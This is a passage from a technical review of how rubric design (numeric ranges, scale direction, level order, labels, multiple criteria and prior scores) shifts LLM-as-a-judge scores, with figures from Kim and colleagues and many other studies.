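Kim and colleagues added two more tests, one of real users' requests and one of writing, and sorted all eight into two groups. On tasks that need judgement, 19.9% of scores moved by more than 10 points on average, compared with 11.8% on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Scoring a response against a written principle needs judgement, so the higher figure seems more relevant to developers.

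The two groups overlap, though. Arena-Hard, a set of difficult open-ended requests, had a rate of 9.9%, lower than the 14.6% for competition mathematics. The highest rate, 26.0%, came from IFEval, which tests whether a response follows explicit instructions. Kim and colleagues put IFEval in the judgement group, but a program can check many of its instructions, such as a minimum number of words. Moving it to the other group would change the averages to 17.9% and 14.6%, a much smaller gap.

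IFEval may be sensitive for a different reason. A response can follow two instructions and ignore a third, so the judge often has to choose a score between the ends of the range. A solution to a mathematics problem is usually right or wrong, so the judge can give it the maximum or minimum score. Partial compliance with a principle, like the melatonin answer's late caveat, also calls for an intermediate score.

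### Scores that stop short of the maximum

Kim and colleagues varied the width and position of a range separately to find out what makes it unstable, this time using 0 to 100 as the reference. When they stretched 0.74 to 1.48 into 0.74 to 15.74, the share of scores that moved fell from 16.0% to 9.6%. Rounding could explain part of the drop. If a judge rounds to one decimal place, each step of 0.1 equals 13.5 points out of 100 on the narrow range and less than one point on the wide one. On the range of 0.3 to 0.7, each step equals 25 points.

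The position of the range could have a far larger effect.

| Range | Most common score | Share of answers that got it | The same score normalised | Scores that moved by more than 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 7 | 7.0 | 77.9% | 100 | 16.0% |
| 6.2 to 7.2 | 7.0 | 58.5% | 80 | 81.5% |
| 3 to 4 | 4.0 | 77.0% | 100 | 15.9% |
| 3.7 to 4.7 | 4.6 | 32.9% | 90 | 59.2% |
| 1.3 to 2.04 | 2.04 | 53.1% | 100 | 12.1% |
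| 3.33 to 4.07 | 4.07 | 38.9% | 100 | 12.4% |

On the range of 6.2 to 7.2, the judge apparently treated 7, the round number near the top, as full marks. But 7.0 rescales to (7.0 − 6.2)/(7.2 − 6.2) = 0.8, or 80 out of 100, so a developer who kept only answers above 85 would reject answers that the judge may have considered excellent. On the range of 6 to 7, the same 7.0 rescales to 100.

An awkward maximum does not always stop the judge from giving full marks. On the range of 1.3 to 2.04, the judge usually gave 2.04, and its second most common score, 2.00, still normalises to 95. The judge also gave the maximum of 4.07 more often than any other score, although 4 was available. On the range of 3.7 to 4.7, a preference for round numbers can't fully explain the judge's use of 4.6, which isn't round. Since 4.6 is nine-tenths of the way up the range, the judge may have been withholding full marks,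 as a teacher does when giving 9 out of 10. Kim and colleagues say the underlying mechanism is still unclear.

The 59.2% for that range may also be too high. If an answer gets 4.6 there and 100 on the reference scale, its normalised scores differ by exactly 10 points, so it should not count as a difference of more than 10. But computers store most decimals inexactly, and in standard floating-point arithmetic the normalised value of 4.6 comes out very slightly below 90. Unless Kim and colleagues allowed for this, their count includes such answers. The 81.5% for 6.2 to 7.2 is less likely to have this error, because an 80 is well over 10 points from a 100.

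These results also depend on which range is used as the reference. On Arena-Hard, 28.8% of the scores on the 0.74 to 1.48 range were more than 10 points away from those on the 0 to 5 range, but only 13.8% were that far from those on the 0 to 100 range. Part of the apparent instability of the 0.74 to 1.48 range therefore comes from the 0 to 5 range, on which the judge gave especially high scores.

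### Ties at the top

On the 0 to 5 scale, the judge gave 78.9% of the answers a 5. Two answers picked at random therefore have about a 62% chance (0.789²) of both getting a 5, and such pairs are no use for training a reward model. The prompt had no labels, so the high scores were not caused by generally worded labels, which can also make a judge lenient.

Many of the answers may have deserved a 5, since GPT-5-mini is good at mathematics and a correct solution deserves full marks. The clustering of scores at 5 is a problem only if it hides differences in quality, which several other studies show it often does.

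*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on 5,000 prompts, each with one response that GPT-4 had preferred and one it had rejected. On a scale of 1 to 10, the preferred responses often averaged above 8, but some judges gave even the rejected ones an average between 7 and 8. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) found that such high scoring depends on the judge. On solutions to research-level mathematics problems, also scored from 1 to 10, two Qwen3 judges put most near 10, while two GPT-OSS judges used much more of the scale.

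Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had a judge score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts so that a program could pick the best. The scores tied in 67% of pairs, and choosing by score achieved only 21.0% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over random choice. The judge's correlation with the reference labels was 0.47 overall but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Much of the overall correlation reflected differences between prompts.

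In a separate test, Landesberg had the judge directly compare two responses to each prompt. This raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21.1% to 61.2%, so the judge could detect many differences that did not appear in its single scores. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) reports a similar result for judges that rated how relevant passages were to a search. These judges gave both passages the same score in roughly 24% to 45% of pairs, most often when the passages were close in quality. When the scores differed, every judge scored the better passage higher more than 85% of the time.

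GPT-5-mini was also grading its own answers in the main experiment, which may have inflated the number of 5s. But the range also affected its grades for other models. In the comparison of eight models whose order stayed the same, switching from a 0–5 range to a 0.74–1.48 range lowered GPT-5-mini's average on Arena-Hard by 7.2 points and the other seven models' averages by about 10. The closest two models were 2.0 points apart on the first range and 1.3 on the second, so models that are nearly equal might still change order.

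The two experiments also give different averages for GPT-5-mini's answers on one mathematics test, 86.5 and 97.8, although both used the same judge and a range of 0 to 5. The answers or some settings must have differed, and that difference moved the average much more than any change of range did on that test in the main experiment.

### Seventeen judges

Kim and colleagues compared 17 judges on just two ranges, 0 to 5 and 0.74 to 1.48. The judges scored GPT-5-mini's answers to difficult questions in science and mathematics, each of which has a known correct answer. This made it possible to measure how well a judge separates right answers from wrong ones:

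separation = P(right answer scores higher) + ½ × P(tie)

The probabilities refer to one right and one wrong answer picked at random, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows eight of the judges. The last column gives the average distance between an answer's normalised scores on the two ranges.

| Judge | Separation | Scores that moved by more than 10 points | Average movement |
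|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.934 | 12.7% | 3.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.930 | 16.7% | 8.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.913 | 22.7% | 6.1 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.907 | 5.3% | 3.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.888 | 94.0% | 41.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.875 | 88.0% | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.841 | 15.7% | 7.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.696 | 99.1% | 56.5 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that stronger and larger judges are generally less sensitive to the range. The model family seems to matter at least as much. Qwen3-8B was far steadier than Llama-3.1-70B, a model almost nine times its size. It was also slightly steadier than the larger Qwen3-32B, which changed 21.0% of its scores.

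A shift of 50 points is too large to come from rounding. Perhaps some judges treated 1 as full marks, as on a scale of 0 to 1. On 0.74 to 1.48, a 1 normalises to only 35. Such a judge could still rank right answers above wrong ones, and Gemma-3-4B did separate them fairly well. Kim and colleagues give only one separation figure per judge, so it isn't clear whether the odd range made the ranking of the answers worse or only distorted their scores.

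The language of the prompt also changed how often the main judge, GPT-5-mini, gave the maximum score on the odd range, 0.74 to 1.48. It scored the same English answers with instructions in four languages, and gave the maximum to 33.9% of them when the instructions were in English, 21.9% in Korean, 14.3% in Chinese and 38.7% in Japanese. A developer who translates a rubric should therefore check the scores again, even if the numeric range stays the same.

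### Saying which response earns the maximum

Kim and colleagues tried two prompts to fix the scoring on the three odd ranges, which end in 7.2, 4.7 and 1.48. One listed all the permitted scores, such as 6.2, 6.3 and so on up to 7.2. The other told the judge to give the maximum to a fully correct, perfect answer, the minimum to a completely incorrect one, and something in between to a partly correct one. The table shows how many scores on 6.2 to 7.2 were still more than 10 points away from those on 0 to 5.

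| Test | Original prompt | List of permitted scores | Maximum explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 64.8% | 25.4% | 3.2% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 63.3% | 25.8% | 14.2% |
| GPQA (science) | 83.5% | 67.0% | 22.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 93.7% | 81.1% | 28.6% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 92.9% | 83.4% | 54.3% |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) | 97.1% | 93.7% | 71.6% |

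Explaining the maximum score worked better than the list on every test, and it worked best in mathematics, where "fully correct" has a clear meaning. On Arena-Hard, most scores remained far from the reference, and the judge gave the maximum to only 24.2% of answers. An open-ended answer can nearly always be improved, so a judge told to reserve the maximum for perfection may rarely use it.

This suggests that a rubric for a principle should describe full compliance. For the melatonin question, "5 = perfect" would leave the judge to guess what a perfect response does, so a better label would be "5 = says clearly that long-term evidence is thin and draws no firm conclusion".

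The repair brings the ranges closer together without reducing ties. On MATH-500, the judge gave the maximum score to 95.4% of answers after the repair, so at least 91% of random pairs would tie. These ties are fine if the answers are correct, but a developer who wants to separate good responses from slightly better ones needs a different fix.

### Averaging over the judge's probabilities

One such remedy uses the probabilities behind the score. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, noticed that one digit often dominated a judge's scores, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5. Their judges also gave whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, which produced many ties. They replaced the single score with the expected rating, which weights each possible score by its probability:

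score = p(s₁) × s₁ + p(s₂) × s₂ + … + p(sₙ) × sₙ

This weighted score can distinguish between responses with the same most likely score. Suppose a judge gives two responses a 0.6 probability of scoring 4, with the remaining 0.4 on a 5 for the first response and on a 3 for the second. Both would normally get a 4, but their weighted scores are 4.4 and 3.6. *TrustJudge* (2025) identifies the loss of this information as a main reason a judge's scores can conflict with its direct comparisons.

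On a set of news summaries, weighting raised the rank correlation with human ratings from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.502 to 0.514 for GPT-4. GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so Liu, Iter and colleagues estimated them by asking for each score 20 times. Weighting lowered Kendall's tau for GPT-4 from 0.446 to 0.418. They attribute this to ties, which make tau misleading for comparing the two methods.

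Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, ran a broader test with four judges and two sets of response pairs in which the better response was known. A judge got one point for picking the better response, half a point for a tie and nothing for picking the worse one. The weighted average beat the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o scored single responses from 1 to 9 on the larger set, using the weighted average raised its accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0%. The same change raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 72.2% to 79.3%.

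Nearly all of this gain came from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of the pairs, and on those pairs the weighted average had an accuracy of 72%, whereas a tie counts as 50%. That adds 0.17 × 22, or about 3.7 percentage points, close to the full gain of 4.0. The same calculation for Llama, with 35% ties and 69% accuracy on them, gives 6.7 of its 7.1 percentage points.

A longer scale did not reliably reduce ties. When Wang and colleagues used 99 points instead of 9, ties between GPT-4o's most likely scores rose from 17% to 20%, perhaps because the judge kept using a few familiar numbers. Llama's ties fell from 35% to 24%, but its accuracy hardly changed. The accuracy of the weighted average fell by 1.3 percentage points for GPT-4o and stayed the same for Llama.

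*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test with a wider choice of ranges. It gave six small judges five ranges, from 1 to 3 up to 1 to 100, on several tasks. Weighted scores usually matched human ratings better than the most likely scores. No range was best overall, and each came first for at least one combination of judge and task. Using human-rated examples to choose the range and scoring method for each task was barely better than always using weighted scores from 1 to 10, with average rank correlations of 0.187 and 0.181 on new examples. Always using weighted scores from 1 to 5 gave 0.149, though all three correlations are low.

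Weighting works less well when the judge writes out its reasoning first, because the judge then usually assigns nearly all of the probability to the score it argued for. Wang and colleagues found that a brief explanation cut the average spread of GPT-4o's probabilities from about 10% of the range to 4%. Llama's weighted scores were 72.7% accurate with an explanation and 79.3% without. These judges are much weaker than current ones, and reasoning may help with difficult principles in ways this test could not detect.

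Developers also need access to the probabilities. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) notes that a commercial service it examined returns them only for the 20 most likely tokens. Twenty should be enough for a scale of 1 to 5 but could leave out some scores on a scale of 0 to 100. The study also applies the idea to yes-or-no verdicts, dividing the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". With an atomic rubric, developers could then distinguish a response that passes at 0.95 from one that passes at 0.55.

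The average also loses some information. Liu, James and colleagues give the example of two judges scoring on a scale of 1 to 3. One puts all its probability on 2 and the other splits it evenly between 1 and 3, so both average 2. When text is graded against a principle, the first result might mean that the text partly complies, and the second that the principle is ambiguous.

Weighted scores can also magnify trivial differences during training. With the advantage formula that Liu, Harrington and colleagues use, ratings of 4.98, 4.99, 4.99 and 5.00 have the same effect as ratings of 3, 4, 4 and 5. If the hundredths are noise, four tied ratings might be better, because they would have no effect.

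### Correcting for a judge's favourite numbers

A weighted score still reflects any bias the judge has towards particular numbers. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn, 2026) measures this bias by asking the judge for random numbers. A judge without the bias should assign each number on a scale of 0 to 4 a probability of 0.2.

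None of the five models did so. Llama and Prometheus tended to choose the highest number, Gemma tended to choose either the lowest or the highest, and Qwen and Mistral often chose 1. These tendencies changed with the range, and changed again when the request for a random number came after the instructions for a scoring task.

The method starts with 100 differently worded requests for a random number and keeps the ten with the most predictable wording. Averaging the model's probabilities over these ten gives P(y), the model's preference for the number y. The correction for each number is:

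B(y) = log U − log P(y)

Here U is the equal share each number would get if the model had no preference, so B is negative for numbers the model favours and positive for those it underuses. When the model later acts as a judge, the method adds λ × B(y) to its raw score for each number before converting the scores to probabilities. λ sets the strength of the correction. The final rating is the average of the numbers, weighted by their corrected probabilities.

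The method multiplies the judge's probability for each score y by (U / P(y)) raised to the power λ, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model, when asked for random numbers from 0 to 4, chooses 4 with probability 0.4 and 3 with probability 0.1. With λ = 1, the correction halves the judge's probability for a 4 and doubles it for a 3. If the judge assigned 0.6 to a 4 and 0.4 to a 3, these become 0.3 and 0.8, or about 0.27 and 0.73 after rescaling. The rating falls from 3.6 to about 3.3.

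The correction helped on three of the four tasks. The table gives average rank correlations with human ratings over the five models.

| Task | No correction | Plain random-number requests | Requests that include the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.619 | 0.650 | 0.715 |
| Relatedness of two sentences | 0.563 | 0.581 | 0.617 |
| Coherence of summaries | 0.344 | 0.350 | 0.380 |
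| Helpfulness of responses | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.138 |

Llama accounts for most of the gain on sentence similarity. Its correlation rose from 0.075 to 0.470 when the requests included the task, while the average of the other four models rose only from 0.755 to 0.776. On sentence relatedness, an older method that measures a model's preferences by giving it an empty input such as "N/A" to score did slightly better, with an average of 0.628.

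The correction made little difference on helpfulness, the task closest to scoring an assistant against a principle. People most often gave these responses a 4, the maximum, but four of the five models gave most of them a 3. The models rarely produced a 3 when asked for random numbers, so the correction made a score of 3 even more likely. The number a model produces most often when asked for a random one may therefore differ from the number it overuses when grading.

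The strength of the correction, λ, is also hard to set. Asato and colleagues chose it from values between 0.1 and 1, using examples with human ratings. Allowing values up to 10 helped in some cases, but it lowered Qwen's correlation on summaries from 0.490 to 0.300 when the requests included the task. The best setting for the examples did not suit the rest of the data. A developer would need human ratings for each new task, and even a few hundred might not be enough to find a reliable setting.

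## Reversing, reordering and renaming the score levels

A judge biased towards certain numbers, a bias that Asato and colleagues measured, can give the wrong score even when it interprets the rubric correctly. One way to detect this is to change which number goes with which description. In their companion study from November 2026, Kim and colleagues reverse the scale, so that 1 means "excellent". Other researchers keep each number with its description but list the levels in a different order, or replace the digits with letters. A judge that follows the descriptions should reach the same verdict after any of these changes.

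### Turning the scale upside down

In the melatonin rubric, reversing the scale swaps the numbers for "mostly complies" and "mostly violates". A judge that follows the words gives a mostly compliant response a 4 on the normal scale and a 2 on the reversed one, which converts back to 6 − 2 = 4. If the judge gives a 4 both times, the reversed score converts to 6 − 4 = 2, so the same response counts as mostly complying in one run and mostly violating in the other. A 3 means the same thing in both directions, so on a five-point scale this test can't detect a judge that favors the midpoint. A scale of 1 to 10 avoids this problem because every score changes meaning when the scale is reversed.

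A judge's scores can also change when nothing in the prompt does. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, judges rated each response ten times at a temperature of 0.7, and at least one rating in five differed from the judge's most common score for that response. Setting the temperature to 0 reduces this variation but doesn't remove it. Kim and colleagues therefore run each judge three times, twice with the normal rubric and once with the reversed one, and calculate:

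deficit = share of scores that match between the two normal runs − share that match between a normal run and the converted reversed run

Two judges that scored news summaries from SummEval show why repeating the scoring with an unchanged rubric is necessary. With the same rubric, Gemma-4-31B matched its own scores 97.7% of the time and gpt-5.4 86.2%. After reversal, they gave the same score in 80.8% and 81.9% of cases. Reversal therefore lowered agreement by about 17 percentage points for Gemma and about 4 for gpt-5.4, even though the two judges look equally reliable from the reversal results alone.

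Kim and colleagues tested seven judges on five sets of responses. In 30 of the 35 combinations, the deficit exceeded 0.02, the margin they allow for ordinary variation. The largest deficit was 0.333, for Gemma on MT-Bench, the only set scored from 1 to 10. Exact matches are harder on a longer scale, so this figure can't be compared with those from the five-point sets. Larger models didn't reliably have smaller deficits. Qwen3.5-122B had a larger deficit than Qwen3.5-27B on four of the five sets.

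A small deficit is weaker evidence of reliability for a judge that varies a lot. Suppose a judge gives a response a 3 half the time and a 4 half the time, so two normal runs match with probability 0.5, and reversal changes the converted scores to 30% 3s and 70% 4s. A normal run and a reversed run then match with probability 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5, so the deficit is zero even though the average score has risen by 0.2. This may make gpt-5.4 look more reliable than it is, because it was less consistent than Gemma to begin with. Repeating the reversed run would help, and Kim and colleagues did so for gpt-4o-mini on part of SummEval. Two normal runs matched 90.2% of the time and two reversed runs 86.6%, but a normal run and a reversed run matched only 65.0% of the time, a gap far too large to be noise.

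The size of the effect also depends on the criterion. For six of the seven judges, reversal affected scores for a summary's coherence or relevance most and scores for its factual consistency least. Kim and colleagues suggest that judges' scores are more stable when they can check a response against an outside source, such as the original article. Their results include an exception relevant to written principles, since safety was the second most affected ability on BiGGen-Bench even though its criteria are comparatively explicit.

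The opposite test reverses what the criterion asks for, so the verdict ought to change. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tried this on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench. The verdict flipped for only 16.8% of Gemma's responses and 32.2% of Llama's. Mistral-7B, a small model, wrote the reversed criteria, and some may not have been true opposites, although the researchers checked them by hand. Still, the low rates suggest that a judge can give stable scores partly because it gives the rubric too little weight. A developer could run both tests on a new principle, since a judge that follows the text should pass both.

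### Averaging the two directions

If a judge favours high numbers, its scores are too high on the normal scale and too low on the reversed scale once converted back, so averaging the two might cancel the bias. Suppose a judge using a 1-to-5 scale always picks a number one step too high, and a response deserves a 4. The judge gives it a 5 on the normal scale. On the reversed scale the right number is 2, but the judge gives a 3, which converts back to 3. The average of 5 and 3 is 4, the correct score. The method works less well at the top of the scale. A response that deserves a 5 gets a 5 on the normal scale, because there is no 6, and a 2 on the reversed scale, which converts to 4, so the average is 4.5 instead of 5.

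Averaging brought the judges' rankings closer to people's than a single normal run did in 13 of 14 combinations of judge and test. The gains were mostly small. For example, Kendall's tau rose from 0.394 to 0.408 for Gemma on SummEval. The largest rise was from 0.316 to 0.356, for gpt-4o-mini on BiGGen-Bench. On three tests where one response in each pair was known to be better, accuracy rose in 17 of 21 combinations, usually by about three percentage points or less.

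Some of this improvement comes from averaging two scores, whatever their direction. The average of two runs is less noisy than a single run, and averages such as 4.5 can break ties between whole-number scores. For the four open models, Kim and colleagues compared averaging one normal and one reversed run with averaging two normal runs or two reversed runs. Mixing the directions did not clearly beat both alternatives in any of the 20 combinations.

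Gemma's results on RewardBench, a set of paired responses that covers helpfulness and safety, help explain why. The mixture was 2.84 percentage points more accurate than two normal runs but only 0.19 points more accurate than two reversed ones. The reversed scale evidently suited Gemma better on this test, so any method that used it did well. On SummEval, the mixture agreed with people slightly less than two normal runs did. Mixing directions is useful mainly when a developer doesn't know which direction suits a judge, and a small set of human ratings might settle that with less work than scoring everything twice.

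### The place of a level in the list

A rubric that lists its levels resembles a multiple-choice question, and language models often favour options in particular positions. *SCOPE* (2025) found that some older models chose the first of five options too often, and others the fourth or last. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) tested for the same bias in judges that score one response at a time.

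A judge that often picks the last level may not prefer that place, because the last level is usually a 5 and many responses deserve a 5. Xu and colleagues solve this by showing the judge each response with ten orders of the levels. Five are rotations of 1-2-3-4-5, such as 2-3-4-5-1, and five are rotations of 5-4-3-2-1. Every number keeps its description and appears twice in each place, so a judge that follows the descriptions will choose each place 20% of the time, however good or bad the responses are.

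The table gives results for 1,600 ratings of news summaries. The fourth column shows how much the judge's Pearson correlation with human ratings rose when Xu and colleagues averaged its scores across the ten orders, compared with ten runs in the usual order. The last column shows how often this averaging changed which of four summaries of the same article ranked first.

| Judge | Chose first place | Chose last place | Rise in correlation | Top summary changed |
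|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% | 0.083 | 41.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% | 0.018 | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% | 0.050 | 38.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% | 0.011 | 26.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6% | 24.3% | 0.035 | 36.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% | 0.027 | 33.2% |

Gemma-3-27B was strongly biased toward the level listed last and GPT-OSS-20B toward the one listed first, so no single order would be neutral for every judge. The bias appeared even though the judges wrote feedback before scoring, and raising the temperature did not reduce it. More reasoning effort had mixed effects on the two GPT-OSS models.

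Across this test and two others, averaging the orders changed the top response for 15% to 41% of prompts. This could matter a good deal when a developer uses rubric scores as rewards or keeps only the best response to each prompt. But place bias probably explains only part of these changes. GPT-OSS-120B had almost no preference for any place, yet its top summary changed for 38.2% of articles. Xu and colleagues attribute this to variation in the scores of individual responses. Ties are another likely cause. With a fixed order and a temperature of 0, a judge gives nearly the same whole number every time, so two summaries can easily share first place. The average of ten orders takes finer values and will usually separate them, so some of the changes may only be broken ties.

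Averaging clearly raised agreement with people in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and test, and never clearly lowered it. Xu and colleagues conclude that averaging helps judges with a strong bias. That fits their results on short stories, where GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-3-27B gained 0.070 to 0.076 and no other judge gained clearly. It fits the summaries less well, since Gemma-3-27B had the strongest bias there but gained less than three other judges. Finer scores probably account for some of the benefit, as they do when a developer averages over a judge's probabilities.

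A few orders are enough, since three captured 70% of the gain from ten and five captured 87%. Repeating the usual order ten times captured only 8%. The orders don't need careful balancing, because ten random ones did about as well as balanced ones. If a judge shows no strong preference for a position, a developer could reasonably keep one order and avoid the extra calls.

Xu and colleagues also tried to fix the bias by rewriting the prompt. Telling judges to ignore the order made almost no difference, and putting the levels in a paragraph instead of a list increased the bias by about a fifth. The most effective change, adding worked reference points for the two ends of the scale, cut the bias by about a third.

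The bias also varied with the number of levels, and for five of the six judges it was weakest with three or five. On the two tests run with both five and nine levels, Gemma-3-27B's bias works out at about 0.147 with five levels and 0.220 with nine, an increase of about half, on a measure that runs from 0 to 1. Xu and colleagues report that it roughly doubled, from 0.114 to 0.220, but their five-level figure averages four tests and their nine-level figure only two.

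### Order effects in people

People also respond to the order of a scale, though usually less strongly. Yan, Keusch and He (2018), in *The Impact of Question and Scale Characteristics on Scale Direction Effects*, examined 628 questions from the 2008 and 2012 American National Election Studies. A random half of the respondents got each scale in one direction and the rest got it reversed. On average, 46.0% of people chose from a given half of the scale when that half came first, and 43.5% did when it came last.

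The direction of the scale made a significant difference to about a quarter of the questions. Nearly all of these effects favoured the options that came first, and only 12 questions showed the opposite. Scales with five or six points were affected about twice as often as those with three or four. The effect was stronger early in the questionnaire than late, which is hard to explain by fatigue.

The judges that Xu and colleagues tested don't share this common direction, and their preferences for certain positions can be stronger. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) found that no language model reproduced all the known human biases in survey answers. The models also reacted to changes that don't affect people's answers. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the options in a survey moved a small model's average answers by about 0.20 on a scale of 0 to 1. The researchers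 note that order effects in people are generally modest. Survey results are therefore a poor guide to which order suits a judge, but Yan and colleagues' recommendation to rotate the order where possible still applies, because it allows the effect of order to be measured and removed.

### Several principles in one prompt

A developer with many principles can save money by asking a judge to score a response against all of them at once, but their order then becomes another source of error. Xu and colleagues asked for four or six scores in one prompt and varied the order of the criteria without changing their scales. A criterion's position significantly affected its score in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. In the most extreme case, Qwen3.5-9B's average score for one criterion differed by 0.80 points out of 5 between its best and worst positions.

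A criterion's score also depends on which other criteria are in the prompt. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared verdicts on single criteria with verdicts from prompts that listed up to ten. On HealthBench, where each verdict is "met" or "not met", Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways for 88.7% of criteria, but every verdict matched for only 36% of conversations. If each of ten verdicts has an independent 0.887 chance of matching, all ten match with probability 0.887¹⁰, or about 0.30, so the changes seem to be scattered across many criteria. Random variation explains little of this, because repeated runs of the same prompt agreed at least 98% of the time.

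The interference grows with the number of criteria. On a test of scientific answers scored from 0 to 4, the average difference between the scores Qwen3-32B gave when judging criteria separately and together rose from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight. In one example from another test, Qwen3-14B gave an answer 3 out of 5 for factual support when it judged that quality alone. With two other criteria in the prompt, the score fell to 2 and the explanation became harsher.

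Many developers avoid the problem by scoring each criterion in a separate call. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does this in its main experiments, citing research on the *halo effect*, in which a rater's impression of one quality affects their ratings of others. Another solution is to train the judge to analyse each criterion in a joint prompt as it would in a separate call. The study of rubric interference did this with Qwen3-8B, which raised the agreement between separate and joint scores on the scientific answers from 77.4% to 91.4%.

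Separate verdicts are not necessarily more accurate, though. On HealthBench, the untrained Qwen3-8B agreed with GPT-4.1 on 72.9% of criteria when it judged them separately and 77.3% when it judged them together. Qwen3-32B did slightly better judging them separately, with 83.0% agreement against 81.5%. Seeing related criteria together may sometimes give a weaker judge useful context. A developer who wants to score several principles together should first compare both methods with human ratings on some examples.

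### Letters and Roman numerals

If the digits themselves cause trouble, one remedy is to replace them with other labels. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) replaced the numbers 1 to 5 with the letters E to A or the Roman numerals i to v. They also tried listing the digits from 5 down to 1 and in random order. Five judges scored responses from four tests at a temperature of 0. The table shows how many scores differed from those given with the usual ascending digits. It also shows GPT-4o's rank correlation with people on BiGGen-Bench, which was 0.567 with the usual format.

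| Format | Scores changed, all judges and tests | Scores changed, GPT-4o on BiGGen-Bench | GPT-4o's correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels listed from 5 to 1 | 20.0% to 46.2% | 23.6% | 0.584 |
| Levels in random order | 19.4% to 39.1% | 22.6% | 0.595 |
| Letters | 17.8% to 36.9% | 18.2% | 0.563 |
| Roman numerals | 15.6% to 51.9% | 16.5% | 0.575 |

Some of these changes must be noise, but there is no repeat run to show how many. As a rough comparison, about 6% of scores changed when Kim and colleagues repeated the same test with gpt-4o-mini, a smaller model related to GPT-4o. If GPT-4o is similarly variable, most of the 16% to 24% in the table is an effect of the format. For judges as variable as gpt-5-mini, where about a fifth of scores changed on repetition, rates of this size could be entirely noise.

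Renaming the score levels can change a model's scores without making them worse. On MT-Bench, using Roman numerals as labels changed 51.9% of Qwen3-32B's scores, and the average change across all responses was 0.69 points. Yet the rank correlation between its scores and GPT-4.1's rose slightly, from 0.696 to 0.716. Much of the change was probably a general shift up or down.

Li, Dou and colleagues recommend an unconventional format, such as letters or descending numbers, and advise against random orders, but their evidence is thin. Roman numerals slightly improved GPT-4o's agreement with people but lowered agreement for DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen judges, and GPT-4o's best result in the table came from the random order. The differences are small and inconsistent, so a developer has little reason to give up ordinary digits unless another format does better in a test on the actual judge.

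### Scores shown to the judge

Some prompts contain a number that is not part of the scale. Many include a *reference answer*, an example response with its score, to show the judge what quality to expect. Li, Dou and colleagues became interested in this when they added one example of a response worth a 4 while testing a financial assistant, and the scores of other, unrelated responses shifted.

In their experiment, giving the judges a reference answer with a score of 5 changed 35% to 49% of the scores, more than most changes of order or symbols did. GPT-4o's scores on BiGGen-Bench moved by 0.56 points on average. The change was usually an improvement, and a reference scored 5 brought the judges' scores closest to people's overall. References scored 1 to 4 were riskier. DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen judges tended to give the response a score close to the reference's. The reference answer adds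 information as well as a number, so the experiment cannot isolate the number's effect.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the number itself. The experiment imitates a common setup in which an assistant revises a response until a judge gives it at least 4 out of 5. Records of earlier attempts can easily end up in the judge's prompt. Eight judges scored 20 fixed texts, sometimes with no record and sometimes with a note that the text was a revision, along with the attempt number and an earlier score. The earlier score was a random number below 4, unrelated to the text.

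Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when they saw the note. The table shows four of them.

| Judge | Average change in score | Change in share scoring 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 points |

The changes in the last row are within the margin of error. Judges with a reputation for strength also had drops, and Claude-4.5-Sonnet's was the largest of the eight.

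The size of the earlier score seems to matter for only some texts. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 averaged 5.00 without the note and 4.36 with it, whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. A note that mentioned only the revision lowered the average to 4.80, so the earlier score doesn't explain the whole drop. On a summary, however, each extra point in the earlier score raised GPT-4.1's new score by 0.27 points. If the relationship is linear, the new score averaged about 3.4 when the earlier score was 1.0 and about 4.2 when it was 3.9, which is close to the 4.25 that the summary received without a note.

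Using an earlier score could be reasonable, because the judge cannot distinguish a random number from a real score, and a real low score would be some evidence of a fault. But a developer who asks for a second score usually wants an independent one. If later scores depend on earlier ones, a single harsh score can lower all that follow, and an improved response may never pass.

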